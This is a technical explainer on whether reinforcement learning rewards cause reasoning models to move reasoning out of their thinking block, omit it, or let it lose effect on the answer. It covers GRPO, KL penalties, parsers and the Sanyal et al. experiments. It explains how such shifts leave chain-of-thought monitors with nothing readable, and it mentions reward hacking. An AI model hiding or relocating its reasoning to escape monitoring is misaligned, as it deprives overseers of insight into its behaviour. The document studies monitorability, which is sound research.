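# Does reinforcement learning move a model's reasoning out of its thinking block? The effects of outcome rewards, format rewards and stop tokens

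## How thinking blocks work and what training rewards

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Most put the working in a thinking block, a stretch of output between special markers, and the answer after it. Everything outside the block is the visible output, which a chat interface normally shows to the user. Developers build these models largely with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and an update to the model's weights makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the program checks only the final answer. The score then does not depend on where the working appears or whether there is any, so training could in principle move the working out of the block or remove it.

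Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 24. Here are three responses, all correct.

| | Thinking block | Visible output |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the block | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 408 | 408 |
| Relocation | (empty) | 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which makes 408. The answer is 408 |
| Omission | (empty) | 408 |

In relocation, the model writes its reasoning in the visible output instead of the thinking block. In omission, it stops writing out its reasoning anywhere, though the network may still work out the product in its internal activations.

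DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, warned in the notes released with its R1 models that they tended to produce an empty thinking block on certain queries and that this could hurt their performance. When the block is empty, the model may have moved its reasoning into the visible output or skipped it, and a reader has to check that output to tell which.

A block can also stay full but no longer affect the answer. For a question q, block text z and answer a, the block has no effect if replacing z with some other text z′ leaves the probabilities of the possible answers unchanged, that is, if P(a | q, z) = P(a | q, z′). The text of such a response looks exactly like the first row of the table, so only an intervention can show the difference, such as changing 408 to 418 inside the block and checking whether the visible answer changes.

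The effect of replacing a think block depends heavily on the replacement text. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) compares several substitute blocks in an image generator that writes a think block before it draws, with the prompt and random seed held fixed. On WISE, a benchmark for image generation, the generator scored 1.27 with its own 131-word reasoning, 0.88 with no plan, and 0.83 with filler of the same length as the reasoning, so the content of the block clearly mattered. But a single sentence from another model that had never seen the generator scored 1.24, which was statistically indistinguishable from the score with the generator's own reasoning. A researcher who had tested only filler would have wrongly concluded that the generator needed its long reasoning, when a short correct description was enough.

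Researchers sometimes deliberately fill a thinking block with text that isn't reasoning. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), a study of when models should skip their reasoning, includes a baseline prompt that puts the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." in the block and then closes it. That response would pass a check for non-empty blocks.

### Templates, channels and parsers

A model generates the text in a thinking block one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by the same process that generates the answer. Only the special tokens at either end distinguish it from other text. In *What Is Reasoning*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) calls the placement of the reasoning a learned convention, since training has taught the model to keep its scratch work on one side of a marker. No separate component does the reasoning, and nothing in the architecture stops the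 same sentences from appearing on the other side.

Many models mark the thinking block with an opening and a closing think tag. The closing tag is the end-of-thinking token. Either the model or the chat template can write these tags. The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into one string of tokens, with markers for each speaker's turn, before the model processes it. The template also determines how that string ends, and therefore where the model starts writing.

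DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, is a hybrid model that can answer with or without a thinking block, depending on a few tokens in the prompt. DeepSeek shows the rendered prompt for the question "1+1=?" in both modes, and only the last token differs. In thinking mode the prompt ends with the opening think tag, so the model continues inside a block, while in non-thinking mode it ends with the closing tag, so the model continues as if its thinking were already over.

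Qwen3, a family of hybrid models from the Chinese company Alibaba, does this slightly differently. Its template for non-thinking mode supplies an empty block that is already closed. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the developers kept the empty block in their non-thinking training examples to keep the format consistent and to let anyone running the model prevent thinking by appending the same block. The flagship models learned the two modes through fine-tuning on a mixture of both kinds of example. The smaller models learned them by imitating the flagships, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026). Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that the two modes share the same weights and differ only in the prompt. Closing the block in advance therefore does not change the model's ability to reason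 at length.

Opening the thinking block in advance is also a weak guarantee that the model will reason inside it. DeepSeek's fix for R1's empty blocks was to force every response to begin with the opening tag and a line break. This prevents the model from producing its usual empty block in one go, but it does not determine what the model writes next. According to NVIDIA's copy of the documentation for the later R1-0528, that version no longer needs the forced opening.

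Harmony, the format of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, uses channels instead of think tags. Each message from the model has a header that names its channel: "analysis" for reasoning, "final" for the answer to the user, and "commentary" mostly for calling outside tools. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for 2 + 2, and the model first writes an analysis message saying that this is simple arithmetic. An end-of-message token closes that message. The model then starts a second message, names the final channel in its header, and writes "2 + 2 = 4." Ronacher notes that the model, not the template, chooses the channel by generating its name.

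The software that runs the model ends generation at a stop string, a token or piece of text that marks either the end of the output or a handover to another step. Harmony has two stop tokens. One marks the end of the whole response. The other marks a tool call, after which the software runs the tool, appends the result and starts the model again. The token that closes a message does not stop generation. If it did, the response would be cut off after the reasoning and before the answer.

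The serving software can also end the block. The Qwen team describes a thinking budget, a limit the user sets on the length of the reasoning. When the reasoning reaches that limit, the software stops it, inserts a note that time is short, and adds the closing tag. The model then answers from the reasoning it has so far. The team did not explicitly train the model to do this and reports that the ability emerged from mixing the two modes.

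After generation, a parser splits the output. In vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, the parser returns a "reasoning" field and a "content" field. According to vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs*, it finds the boundary by the start and end tags. The split depends only on those tags, not on what the text contains, so for the answer to 17 × 24 with its reasoning moved outside the block, the reasoning field would be empty and the content field would hold all the arithmetic. vLLM also looks for tool calls only in the content field, so it would not act on one that the model wrote inside its thinking block.

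According to NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing*, some parsers treat the output as reasoning from the first token, while others require an opening tag. The same documentation warns that the switch for thinking mode only changes how the template renders the prompt, so a model may still reason when thinking mode is off.

This matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several AI laboratories, argued for this practice in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A monitor that receives only the reasoning field misses any reasoning that has moved elsewhere, has nothing to read if the model omits its reasoning, and may be misled if the thinking block has no effect on the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists changes to reinforcement learning rewards among the developments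 that could leave monitors without readable text.

### Outcome rewards and the arithmetic of GRPO

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer or result is correct. For mathematics, it is usually r = 1 if the extracted answer matches the reference and r = 0 otherwise. For code, unit tests replace the reference answer. Nathan Lambert gives the sum of the primes below 20 as an example in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models. The response adds the primes step by step and puts 77 in a box, a simple pattern match extracts the boxed answer, and the reward is 1 regardless of how the model reached it. Lambert's sample response has no thinking block and shows its working in the visible text, yet it receives the full reward. All three answers to 17 × 24 would too, provided each put 408 in a box.

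A reward becomes a change in the model through a training algorithm, and the one that recurs in this field is GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each question the model generates a group of G responses, and each receives a reward. GRPO then computes for response i an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

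If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in correct responses more probable and those in wrong responses less probable, whether or not they affected the answer. If two of the correct responses have their reasoning in the thinking block and two have it in the visible output, all four receive the same advantage, so the update reinforces the tokens that determined where the reasoning went in both pairs. If all 16 responses are correct, every reward equals the mean and the outcome reward contributes nothing to the update.

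Two further terms keep the updates in check. GRPO clips the ratio between a response's new and old probability, which limits how much any one step can exploit a high advantage. It also subtracts a KL penalty, a cost for letting the model's output probabilities drift from those of a reference model, normally the one that training started from. With π_θ for the probability of a response under the model in training and π_ref for its probability under the reference, the penalty is

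β · (π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1)

where β sets its weight. The expression is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise. In principle this favours the habits of the reference model, and where it writes its reasoning is one of them. In practice β is often small. Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.001, and so did DeepSeek for R1. At that weight, a response that has become twice as probable as it was under the reference costs about 0.0002, next to advantages of the order of 1.

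### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) set out the training recipe that many later projects started from. Lambert's survey of the following year's reasoning models describes Qwen3, for example, as a similar recipe applied to new models. DeepSeek's first experiment, R1-Zero, applied GRPO directly to a base model, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained on worked examples of reasoning. The prompt asked for reasoning between think tags and then an answer between answer tags. The model produced 16 responses to each question. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

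The introduction to the paper describes the reward as resting solely on the correctness of the final answer. That is not quite what DeepSeek did. The reward had two parts with equal weight,

r = r_accuracy + r_format

and the second is a format reward: a reward for putting text in the required structure, here for enclosing the reasoning in think tags. DeepSeek wanted the reasoning clearly delimited so that people could interpret and analyse it. Both parts came from fixed rules. The developers declined to use a neural reward model (a second network trained to score responses) for reasoning tasks, because in their experience large-scale training led to reward hacking, in which the model finds outputs that score well without being good. Retraining the scorer would also have cost a good deal of computing power.

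Dividing by the standard deviation gives an equally weighted format reward more influence than it may seem to have. Suppose each part is worth 1, all 16 responses are correct, and 8 use the tags properly. The rewards are then 2 and 1, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. On questions the model has already mastered, only the format reward differs between responses, so it alone determines the update, at full strength.

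What the model learns from a format reward depends on what the rule checks. A rule that checks only for a pair of tags in the right order would give full marks to both the relocated and the omitted answer to 17 × 24, even though their thinking blocks are empty. A rule that also requires some text between the tags would reject both but still accept a block of filler. Projects since R1 have tried several variants of the rule.

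The location of text also affected the score when DeepSeek trained R1. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the developers added a language consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the block that were in the target language, even though it slightly reduced performance. For general requests, where no rule can check the answer, they did use neural reward models. The harmlessness model scored the whole response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek had the helpfulness model score only the final summary so that it would interfere less with the reasoning. A rambling false start could therefore lower the helpfulness score if it appeared in the visible output, but not if it appeared inside the block.

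## What theory predicts when only the answer is rewarded

If DeepSeek had left the format reward out of R1-Zero's training, the only reward would have come from checking the answer. Let A(y) be the answer that the checking program extracts from a response y, so that the reward is r(y) = R(A(y)). Suppose y′ is the same response with its working moved from the thinking block to the visible output. If the program extracts the same answer from both, then A(y′) = A(y) and the rewards are equal. An outcome reward therefore does not directly train a model to use the block or to avoid it.

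When rewards are 0 or 1, many different models can reach a perfect score, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the objective is flat across all of them. A model that always produces one particular correct response scores the same as one that spreads its probability over every correct response. A model that always reasons in the thinking block therefore scores the same as one that never does or one that alternates, provided all three are always right.

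The equality can fail if the grading program reads only part of the response. Some graders take the answer from the text after the last end-of-thinking token and give zero to any response whose thinking block never closes. If a response reaches the length limit inside the block, a correct boxed answer there scores 0, while the same text after an empty, closed block would score 1.

When only the answer is rewarded, moving a fixed text into or out of the thinking block does not change the reward. But a model in training generates new text in each place, and what it writes in one may be more accurate or shorter than what it writes in the other. These differences can lead training to favor one place, even though the reward itself favors neither.

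### Indirect pressures on placement

The most obvious of these is a difference in accuracy. If a model gets 80% of questions right when it reasons in the block and 85% when it reasons in the visible output, responses with visible reasoning have higher advantages on average, and GRPO makes them more common. Accuracy could also be higher in the block. A model with long training in thinking mode probably reasons better there, while one that learned from worked solutions written as ordinary answers may reason better outside it. A later section covers Zhu and colleagues' measurements of the GRPO signal for thinking-mode behaviour in Qwen3.

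Length limits can produce such a gap even if the reasoning is equally good in both places. An R1-style recipe in the *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's library for training language models, stops each response at 32,768 tokens. This limit covers the whole response, so moving the reasoning out of the block doesn't in itself save tokens. But a model may have learned to write more inside the block. Suppose it is right 85% of the time when it finishes, and the limit cuts off 10% of the responses that reason inside the block but only 4% of those that reason outside it. The average rewards are then about 0.77 and 0.82, so reasoning outside the block has an advantage of about 0.05.

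A length penalty subtracts reward for long responses. In another recipe from the same documentation, Hugging Face sets a limit of 20,480 tokens and penalizes responses that come close to it. A penalty on the whole response encourages shorter reasoning, or none, wherever the reasoning is. A penalty that counts only the tokens in the thinking block gives the model a direct incentive to move its reasoning out of the block. At 0.0001 per token, a model that moved 500 tokens of reasoning into the visible output would gain 0.05 in reward without shortening its response.

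Earlier training matters because it determines what the model does at the start. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes the model's policy, which is its probability distribution over responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, for any positive β, the best policy keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded responses the same as in the reference model. If 90% of a model's correct responses have their reasoning in the thinking block at the start, 90% would still have it there at the end.

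The path of training may strengthen the habit further. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified learner that chooses directly among outcomes and follows the exact gradient of its expected reward. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p and advantages a, they find

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

so of two equally rewarded outcomes with positive advantages, the more common one grows faster. Take a question on which the learner is right with its reasoning in the block 45% of the time, right with its reasoning outside 5% of the time, and wrong otherwise. Integrating the equation shows that by the time accuracy reaches 99%, the block's share of the correct responses has risen from 90% to about 99%. The same process would entrench the visible output if that had been the initial habit. It slows as the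 learner stops making mistakes, because the advantages of the correct responses shrink towards zero. A language model also shares its weights across outcomes and questions, so these numbers illustrate the direction of the effect better than its size.

In small samples, where the model reasons can correlate with correctness by chance. In a group of 16 responses from a model that uses the block 90% of the time, about 14 reason in the block and 2 outside. If accuracy is 80% in both places, the two outside are both correct in 64% of groups, which makes reasoning outside look better than reasoning in the block unless the other 14 are all correct too. In most other groups it looks worse. These errors average out over many groups, but slowly. If the accuracies were instead 80% and 85%, it would take about 2,300 responses for the difference to reach twice its standard error. A chance lead is most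 likely to matter early in training and when both placements are about equally common, because the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe can then amplify it.

### A two-option example

A model with only two options shows how an advantage and a KL penalty combine. Let p be the probability of reasoning in the block, p₀ its value in the reference model, and Δ the average reward in the block minus the average reward outside it. Up to a constant, training maximises

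pΔ − β [p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp(Δ/β)

The optimal odds of using the block are the starting odds times exp(Δ/β). GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same relation for any pair of responses. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives it as the optimum of a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know.

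Suppose the model initially uses the thinking block 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), and reasoning in the visible output scores 0.05 higher, so Δ = −0.05.

| β | Optimal odds | Use of the block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 × exp(−0.5) ≈ 5.5 | about 85% |
| 0.01 | 9 × exp(−5) ≈ 0.06 | about 6% |
| 0.001 | 9 × exp(−50) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²¹ | practically zero |

The first two rows differ greatly because training trades reward against drift. Going from 90% to 6% raises the average reward by 0.042 but also produces a KL divergence of about 2. The penalty for that divergence is 0.02 at β = 0.01 and 0.2 at β = 0.1, so the gain in reward exceeds the penalty only at the lower β.

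The last row uses the β that DeepSeek chose for R1. Many projects now drop the penalty entirely. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* sets β to zero by default and describes leaving the term out as common practice. In the two-option model, even the smallest gap would then eventually lead to a complete switch.

A KL penalty also does little to keep reasoning inside the thinking block. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which studies training that rewards agreement with the majority answer, proves that the KL penalty for degrading the reasoning grows at least in proportion to its length, provided a fixed share of its tokens change. But changing a single token can be enough to move the reasoning out of the block. Once the model has closed the block early, it can continue with text that the reference model would also have written at that point, and the penalty stays at about 2 whether the reasoning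 takes 50 tokens or 5,000.

Of the example's three simplifications of real training, the assumption of fixed average rewards matters most. Under this assumption, reasoning in the visible output stays 5 points more accurate throughout training, so the model can increase its reward only by switching to it. In real training, the model also becomes more accurate within each placement. Dymetman considers the opposite extreme, a policy that can adjust the probability of every complete response separately. As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the reference model restricted to its correct responses. The odds of using the block on a given question then change only by the ratio of the two starting accuracies, from 9 to 9 × 0.80/0.85 ≈ 8.5, which is a probability of about 89%. The 5-point gap reduced use of the block to 6% in the example, but here it reduces it by less than one percentage point,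 because the optimal policy makes no mistakes in either place and switching further would not increase its reward.

A real model probably falls between these extremes, since it can't eliminate every wrong response individually. Dymetman argues that for such a model, a small β favours a slightly more accurate policy over one that stays close to the restricted reference. In his toy example with five possible outputs, one policy is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Once β is small enough, it beats a policy that is correct 93% of the time and keeps nearly the original mix. If a model can easily gain its last few points of accuracy by changing where it places its reasoning, the two-option result becomes more realistic.

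Considering only two options leaves out responses that omit reasoning and responses that split it between the two places. The same formula would apply to each additional option, with its own starting probability and average reward. An option that the reference model almost never uses becomes common only if its advantage is large or β is small.

The formula describes training that has reached its optimum, but developers usually stop earlier. GRPO also differs from the objective behind the formula. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is about 0.4 at 80% accuracy, so a gap of 0.05 becomes roughly 0.13. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), the policies GRPO settles on do not follow the exponential rule. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in practice estimate the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the trained and reference models.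 Their solution for that case gives about 83% use of the thinking block at β = 0.1 and 18% at β = 0.01, so the qualitative result still holds.

### Thinking as an action that earns nothing

This leaves open why a model should write out reasoning at all. Hanna and Corrado (2025) address this question in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* by adding thoughts to the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. In their "thought MDP", an agent has an environment state s and a separate thought state τ. An ordinary action changes s and may earn a reward. A thought action changes only τ and earns no reward, but it can change what the agent does next.

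They prove that an optimal policy in this model never takes a thought action. Taking k thought actions before an ordinary action would multiply the value of the policy's position by γᵏ, where γ < 1 is a discount on later rewards, so taking the same ordinary action immediately would be strictly better. Thinking emerges only because training starts from an imperfect policy. A step of policy improvement selects a thought action only if the policy already does better in the new thought state than in the old one.

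Their example is a line of ten positions with a goal at one end and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The starting policy walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent thinks first, by switching to the second thought state, and then walks to the goal. After four rounds it still thinks first when it is far from the goal, but walks directly when it is near. After ten rounds it never thinks. If language models followed this pattern, reasoning would help them early in training, but they would eventually omit it.

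That conclusion depends on two assumptions that often fail for language models. The first is that later rewards are discounted. GRPO in its usual form has no discount factor γ, so a correct answer earns the same reward after 1,000 tokens as after 10. Without a discount or some other penalty on length, the proof shows only that answering directly is as good as thinking first. The second assumption is that the agent can learn the best direct action in every state. A language model does only a limited amount of computation before each token, and some answers require more. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task of this kind, in which the model receives the links of two separate chains and a starting point and must name the end of the chain that begins there. It can't do this in a single step, but it can by writing out the links one at a time.

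For tasks like these, Hanna and Corrado's condition for thinking seems easy to satisfy. They gave 11 language models sums of several four-digit numbers, with and without the intermediate totals in the prompt. Including the totals raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 5% to 96%, and every other model improved too. Because the researchers supplied correct totals, the test shows that good working helps a model, but not that the model would produce equally good working itself.

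Reasoning can disappear when it adds little. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models to produce a final answer from several candidate solutions. Response length fell quickly during training at every model size, and the models often filled their reasoning section with the placeholder words from the instructions. A variant trained to answer directly was only slightly less accurate.

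In Hanna and Corrado's thought MDP, thoughts are all the tokens that don't affect how the response is scored. When a parser extracts only the boxed answer, reasoning in the visible output counts as thought, just like reasoning in the thinking block, so moving it from one to the other changes nothing in the MDP.

One of their experiments nevertheless resembles relocation. They pre-trained an agent to walk to two corners of a grid, each associated with a special symbol, and then rewarded it for visiting both in order. An agent that could output the symbols as thoughts learned quickly and used them to trigger each walk. Another agent could not output them but still learned, more slowly. It apparently triggered the walks with ordinary, visible moves instead, since a few steps down made the pre-trained policy keep heading for the lower corner.

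### Reward on the output and reward on the reasoning

A different account divides the total reward into an output reward, which depends only on the final output, and a reasoning reward, which depends only on the reasoning text. It holds that the output reward affects the model's computation, because the model has to work out a good answer somehow, while the reasoning reward affects the wording of the reasoning text.

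Problems arise when the reasoning reward and the output reward conflict, meaning that no text can both earn a high reasoning reward and describe the computation that the output reward requires. A reward for capital letters in the thinking block would be compatible with the output reward, because a model could still work out 17 × 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340 and adding 68. A penalty on digits and number words would conflict with any written multiplication. A reward for correct intermediate steps would encourage the model to write out the calculation that the output reward requires. With an outcome reward alone, there is no reasoning reward to cause a conflict, so the account implies that the reasoning stays readable.

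This assumes that the model's reasoning is transparent at the start and that the model needs the reasoning text to reach the answer. On easy tasks, the second assumption is often false. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks and measured how much its answers changed when they cut its reasoning short. This dependence on the text fell during training on 19 of the tasks, even though no reward penalised the text. On tasks where it ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well.

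The account also assumes a fixed boundary between reasoning and output, which relocation removes. If a developer penalises digits in the block but not in the answer, the model could escape the conflict by doing its arithmetic in the visible output, where it would remain readable. Once reasoning is in the visible output, though, any reward for a concise or polite answer, such as DeepSeek's helpfulness score for R1, also applies to the reasoning.

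### Reasoning that outlives its use

The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* offers an explanation for why a model might keep writing out reasoning it no longer uses. GRPO reinforces useless tokens along with useful ones, so reasoning can become more common because it appeared with correct answers, whether or not it helped produce them. If the model later learns to find the answer internally, the written reasoning no longer affects the reward, so nothing removes it.

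The essay's main example is a model that plays a loan officer and is rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving Canadian applicants. Andy Arditi, who had studied this setting with colleagues, tested the trained model by forcing it to give its recommendation immediately. It then followed the rule 73.6% of the time under the original prompt and 81.3% under a prompt that did not ask for analysis, compared with 99.5% when it reasoned first.

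The essay attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format and concludes that the reasoning is vestigial. The numbers support a weaker conclusion. If guessing would score 50%, the model kept about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing when it lost its reasoning. So the network could do much of the task internally, but the written reasoning may have contributed the rest. The task is also very simple. In reply to a question about long proofs, the essay's author suggests that a model might do several steps internally at a time and still write them all out. The loan experiment doesn't test this prediction.

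A commenter objected that useless reasoning would mostly disappear under a strong length penalty and a purely outcome-based reward. The author agreed and expected the loan officer to end up writing no reasoning. Useless reasoning thus persists by default only when extra tokens aren't penalized. The author still advised against the penalty because it would encourage a model to hide more reasoning in fewer tokens.

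### Relocation, omission and loss of effect

The accounts differ most on what happens to reasoning that a model no longer needs. In the thought MDP, it disappears as soon as delay reduces the reward, whereas according to the vestigial account it stays until something penalises length. The division into output and reasoning rewards applies mainly to tasks where the model needs the text.

| | Relocation | Omission | Loss of effect |
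|---|---|---|---|
| Thought MDP | No preference between places; possible if thinking in the block is unavailable or less useful | Expected when the model can answer as well directly and tokens have a cost | Temporary if tokens have a cost; otherwise undetermined |
| Output and reasoning rewards | Not expected from an outcome reward; a possible escape from a conflicting reward on the block | Not expected on tasks that need written steps, unless a length penalty conflicts with them | Expected when the rewards conflict |
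| Vestigial reasoning | Not expected without a correlation with reward; the initial placement persists | Expected on simple tasks under a length penalty | Expected by default once the network can answer internally |

An outcome reward alone does not move reasoning out of the thinking block in any of the three. The move requires some asymmetry between reasoning inside and outside the block, such as a difference in accuracy, a penalty that applies only inside the block, or a block that the model cannot use. If β is small or zero, even a slight asymmetry could be enough, provided that training does not remove it before the model switches.

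## Experiments in which the model may skip the thinking block

*Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a direct test of this prediction. The researchers trained six language models with a rule that gives the same reward to a response with or without a thinking block, and they report that all six stopped using the block. Other researchers have given models extra reward for leaving the block empty, because long reasoning on easy questions wastes computing power. Some of these models left the block empty but kept reasoning in the visible output.

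### A free choice of format

Sanyal and colleagues compared two format rewards. Their strict reward accepted only a thinking block followed by an answer block that contained a boxed answer. Their composite reward also accepted alternating thinking and answer blocks, or an answer block alone. In the composite runs, a response in any accepted format earned 3 points and any other response lost 4. A separate outcome reward gave 3 points for a correct boxed answer and subtracted 5 for a wrong or unreadable one. A correct, well-formed response therefore scored 6 with or without a thinking block.

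The models were Gemma-3 (4B and 12B), Qwen-2.5 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Yi 6B, where B stands for billions of parameters. None of them had a built-in thinking mode, so they had to learn to use the tags from the prompt and the rewards. The tasks covered mathematics, programming and logic. The researchers trained the models with DAPO, REINFORCE++ and a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. DAPO discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and REINFORCE++ learns from a single response per question.

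According to the paper, every composite run converged on an answer block with no thinking block before it. The table gives the final accuracies in percent, strict first and composite second. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, rStar-Coder contains competition programming problems, ReClor tests logical reading comprehension, and Planning-Mystery contains planning puzzles.

| Task | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Yi 6B | Gemma-3 12B |
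|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.4 / 73.1 | 92.4 / 85.5 | 86.2 / 82.9 | 89.5 / 84.8 | 85.1 / 83.8 | 94.6 / 86.4 |
| rStar-Coder | 55.8 / 53.5 | 73.2 / 73.6 | 64.1 / 59.2 | 74.0 / 72.6 | 68.3 / 63.7 | 76.1 / 72.3 |
| ReClor | 73.2 / 69.4 | 80.1 / 73.8 | 78.3 / 72.7 | 81.0 / 76.5 | 68.4 / 65.1 | 85.5 / 81.2 |
| Planning-Mystery | 58.3 / 55.9 | 77.5 / 73.8 | 74.9 / 70.6 | 76.8 / 77.3 | 71.2 / 67.7 | 81.2 / 76.5 |

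Strict training wins 21 of the 24 comparisons, and its average lead across all 24 is 3.6 points. Its three losses are all under one point and may be noise, but the paper gives no error bars. The paper describes these results inconsistently. The main text says strict training wins on GSM8K for all models, which is wrong for Gemma-3 4B. The caption says the results are mixed, with neither reward consistently ahead, which understates the difference.

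The reward may not be the only cause of the gap, because the two conditions also used different prompts. The strict prompt told the model to think first and then answer. The composite prompt told the model it could choose to think if it did not feel comfortable answering. Sanyal and colleagues regard this wording as neutral, but it presents thinking as a fallback. A model that starts out using the block on a minority of questions could stop using it through the feedback described earlier, in which the more common of two equally rewarded outcomes grows faster. The paper does not report how often each model used the block before training.

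The composite reward can also favour dropping the thinking block because the shorter format is easier to get right. A response with a thinking block needs two pairs of tags in the right order, while a response with only an answer block needs one pair. A format error lowers the reward by 7 points (from +3 to −4), and a wrong answer lowers it by 8 (from +3 to −5). If dropping the block lowers accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, the model loses about 0.29 in average reward. It recovers that loss if its format error rate also falls by about 4 percentage points. A drop of that size seems quite possible for models that had never used these tags, and maximising the total reward would then mean dropping the block despite the lower accuracy.

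It is also unclear how many runs the word "every" covers. The paper reports about 7.5 GPU-hours for a typical run and about 200 for the whole project. At that rate, the 48 accuracies in the table alone would require 360 GPU-hours. Unless many runs were much shorter than the typical one, the experiments can't have covered every combination of model, task and algorithm.

### What the answer blocks contained

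Sanyal and colleagues describe the result as a complete omission of intermediate reasoning, but the sample responses in their appendix are less clear-cut. These are Qwen-2.5 7B's answers to three mathematics problems after each kind of training.

In the first problem, a ship travels up and down a river and the model has to find two speeds. The composite-trained model opens its answer block by assigning letters to the unknowns and reaches 10 and 2 km/h, when the correct speeds are 10 and 4 km/h. In the second, about a chord of a circle, it again reasons inside the answer block, starting from the area of the circle, and gets an angle of 65.427 degrees instead of 124.806. The third asks how much the last of four boys paid towards a boat. The whole response is the number 10 in answer tags, but the boy paid 13 dollars. The first two responses are therefore relocation and the third is omission.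 The strict-trained model answered all three problems correctly.

Three hand-picked examples can't establish how common each outcome was, but most of Qwen-2.5 7B's GSM8K answers probably still contained some working after composite training. The model still solved 85.5% of the problems, which take several steps of arithmetic. The same model scored only 5% on Hanna and Corrado's sums of four-digit numbers when it had no intermediate totals to work from. GSM8K uses easier numbers, but 85.5% without any written working would be surprising for a model of this size.

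The composite rule would have allowed the models to move reasoning into the answer block, since it doesn't limit the text between the answer tags. The paper reports that responses became much shorter in the runs where it tracked length, so the models probably dropped some reasoning as well as moving some. Separating the two effects would require counting the answer blocks with and without working.

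### Nested formats and larger rewards

To find out why the models settled on the simplest format, Sanyal and colleagues ran a second experiment with three nested format requirements. The easy format requires only a boxed answer somewhere in the response. The medium format requires that box to be inside answer tags, and the hard format also requires a thinking block before the answer tags. A response in the hard format therefore receives all three rewards, which are equal in size.

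The models learned the formats in order of difficulty. The easy reward levelled off after 200 to 300 training steps, the medium reward began to rise steeply only then, and the hard reward rose last. The results section and the figure caption both describe the hard format as learned last. Because they describe the curves, they should take precedence over the paper's introduction, which says the models never learned that format. The introduction seems to have carried over the result of a different test, described below.

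The paper interprets the order as a law that models learn the simplest part of a reward first. Some of that order follows from the design, because every response in the hard format also counts as medium and easy, so the success rate for the easy format can never be lower than for the other two. Only the delay is informative, because the medium format could have improved alongside the easy one and mostly did not.

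In another experiment, the researchers set the rewards at 1, 2 and 4. Counting only the requirements a response meets, a boxed answer alone earns 1, a boxed answer in answer tags earns 3, and a full response with a thinking block earns 7. The model again learned the easy format first. The other two made little progress for the first 150 to 200 steps, then rose together.

This experiment doesn't support the abstract's claim that the collapse to answer-only responses persists even when the complex format has up to four times the weight. The models still learned the easy format first, but they did learn to produce the thinking block. They eventually used the block in both nested experiments, where it earned extra reward, and dropped it under the composite reward, where it earned nothing extra.

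In the test where the models never learned the hard format, the formats were mutually exclusive and the test rewarded them equally. All the models converged on the easy format, and the rewards for the other two stayed at their initial negative values throughout training, even though the strict prompt asked for a thinking block.

This result shows that the models did not learn to use answer tags, but it does not show whether they reasoned. The easy format in this test was any text that ended with a boxed answer, so a page of reasoning or a thinking block would qualify if a box followed it. The result is therefore not strong evidence that the models prefer to skip thinking.

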